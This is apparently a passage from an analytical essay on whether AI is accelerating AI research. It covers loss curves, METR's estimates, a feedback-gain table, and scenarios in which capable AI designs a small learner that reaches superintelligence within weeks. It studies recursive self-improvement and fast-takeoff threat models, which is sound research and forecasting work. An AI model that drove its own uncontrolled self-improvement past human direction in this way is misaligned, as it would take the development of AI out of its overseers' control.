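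This sounds more dramatic than a twofold speed-up, but it isn't clear that AI caused it. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to train much larger models, and that once it succeeded, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the steep fall would be a company catching up, and it should level off.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and pointed out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Conversely, indices of ability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. One possible explanation for this gap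 is METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Does a doubled pace lead to a takeoff?

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Some well-informed people had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

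Very different futures are possible after the pace of progress doubles. Suppose people alone produce one unit of progress a year, and each unit leads to extra progress the next year, in proportion to the feedback gain.

| Feedback gain | Pace after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | levels off at 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | levels off at 5 |
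| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 7.7 | no limit |

After one year, all three figures are within METR's uncertainty range. The model is too simple to forecast anything, and it fixes each round at a year, which AI might shorten. But it shows why we can't tell from a single estimate of the pace whether progress will take off. If AI research becomes four times as fast without a matching rise in computing power, that will be much stronger evidence of growing feedback.

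The measurements weaken the view that AI must match people at everything before it can speed up its own development. AI seems to have done so at Anthropic while people still directed the work and the company's best public model failed at most freelance jobs. This fits Christiano's prediction that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. However, the accelerating system includes expert researchers, so it isn't below human level as a whole. Nobody has shown that the AI could keep up the pace without them.

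### Would capable AI find a small program first?

The loop at these companies relies on very large models, laboratories full of people, and data centres. It is evidence about whether AI can help to improve AI, but it doesn't show whether a short program could do the same without a large model.

If there is such a program, today's AI might help to find it. If training a candidate to adult level takes one processor two weeks, as Byrnes guesses, the 4,000 processors that Mistral used for Large 4 could test about 100,000 candidates a year. Companies have many times as many processors, and their models can write the code for each candidate.

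Byrnes expected in 2025 that language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine, and that people would make the discovery. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the first prediction, because he had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody could find. But a computer can check a finished proof, whereas a new learning method might need a long series of experiments before anyone could tell whether it worked.

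The search would be hardest if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system looks useless until it is nearly complete. An AI that judged early versions by their test scores would reject them because existing language models score higher. Similarly, none of the Avida populations rewarded only for the final function evolved it. In Epoch AI's test, after several poor results, one model gave up on a method known to work. More processors or more copies of the same model would not fix that kind of mistake, though a model with better judgement might avoid it.

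Whether a fast takeoff begins below human level depends on who or what first discovers the design for the AI that takes off. Suppose an AI with superhuman research ability designs a small learner, which then rises from random connections to superintelligence in a few weeks. The learner started far below human level, but the AI that designed it was already superhuman at research. For a takeoff to begin below human level in the fuller sense, people or fairly weak AI would have to find the design first. That could still happen, since Byrnes thinks the crucial work consists of cheap experiments on small models that thousands of people could run. But each improvement in AI's research ability makes it less likely that they will find the design before large AI systems do.
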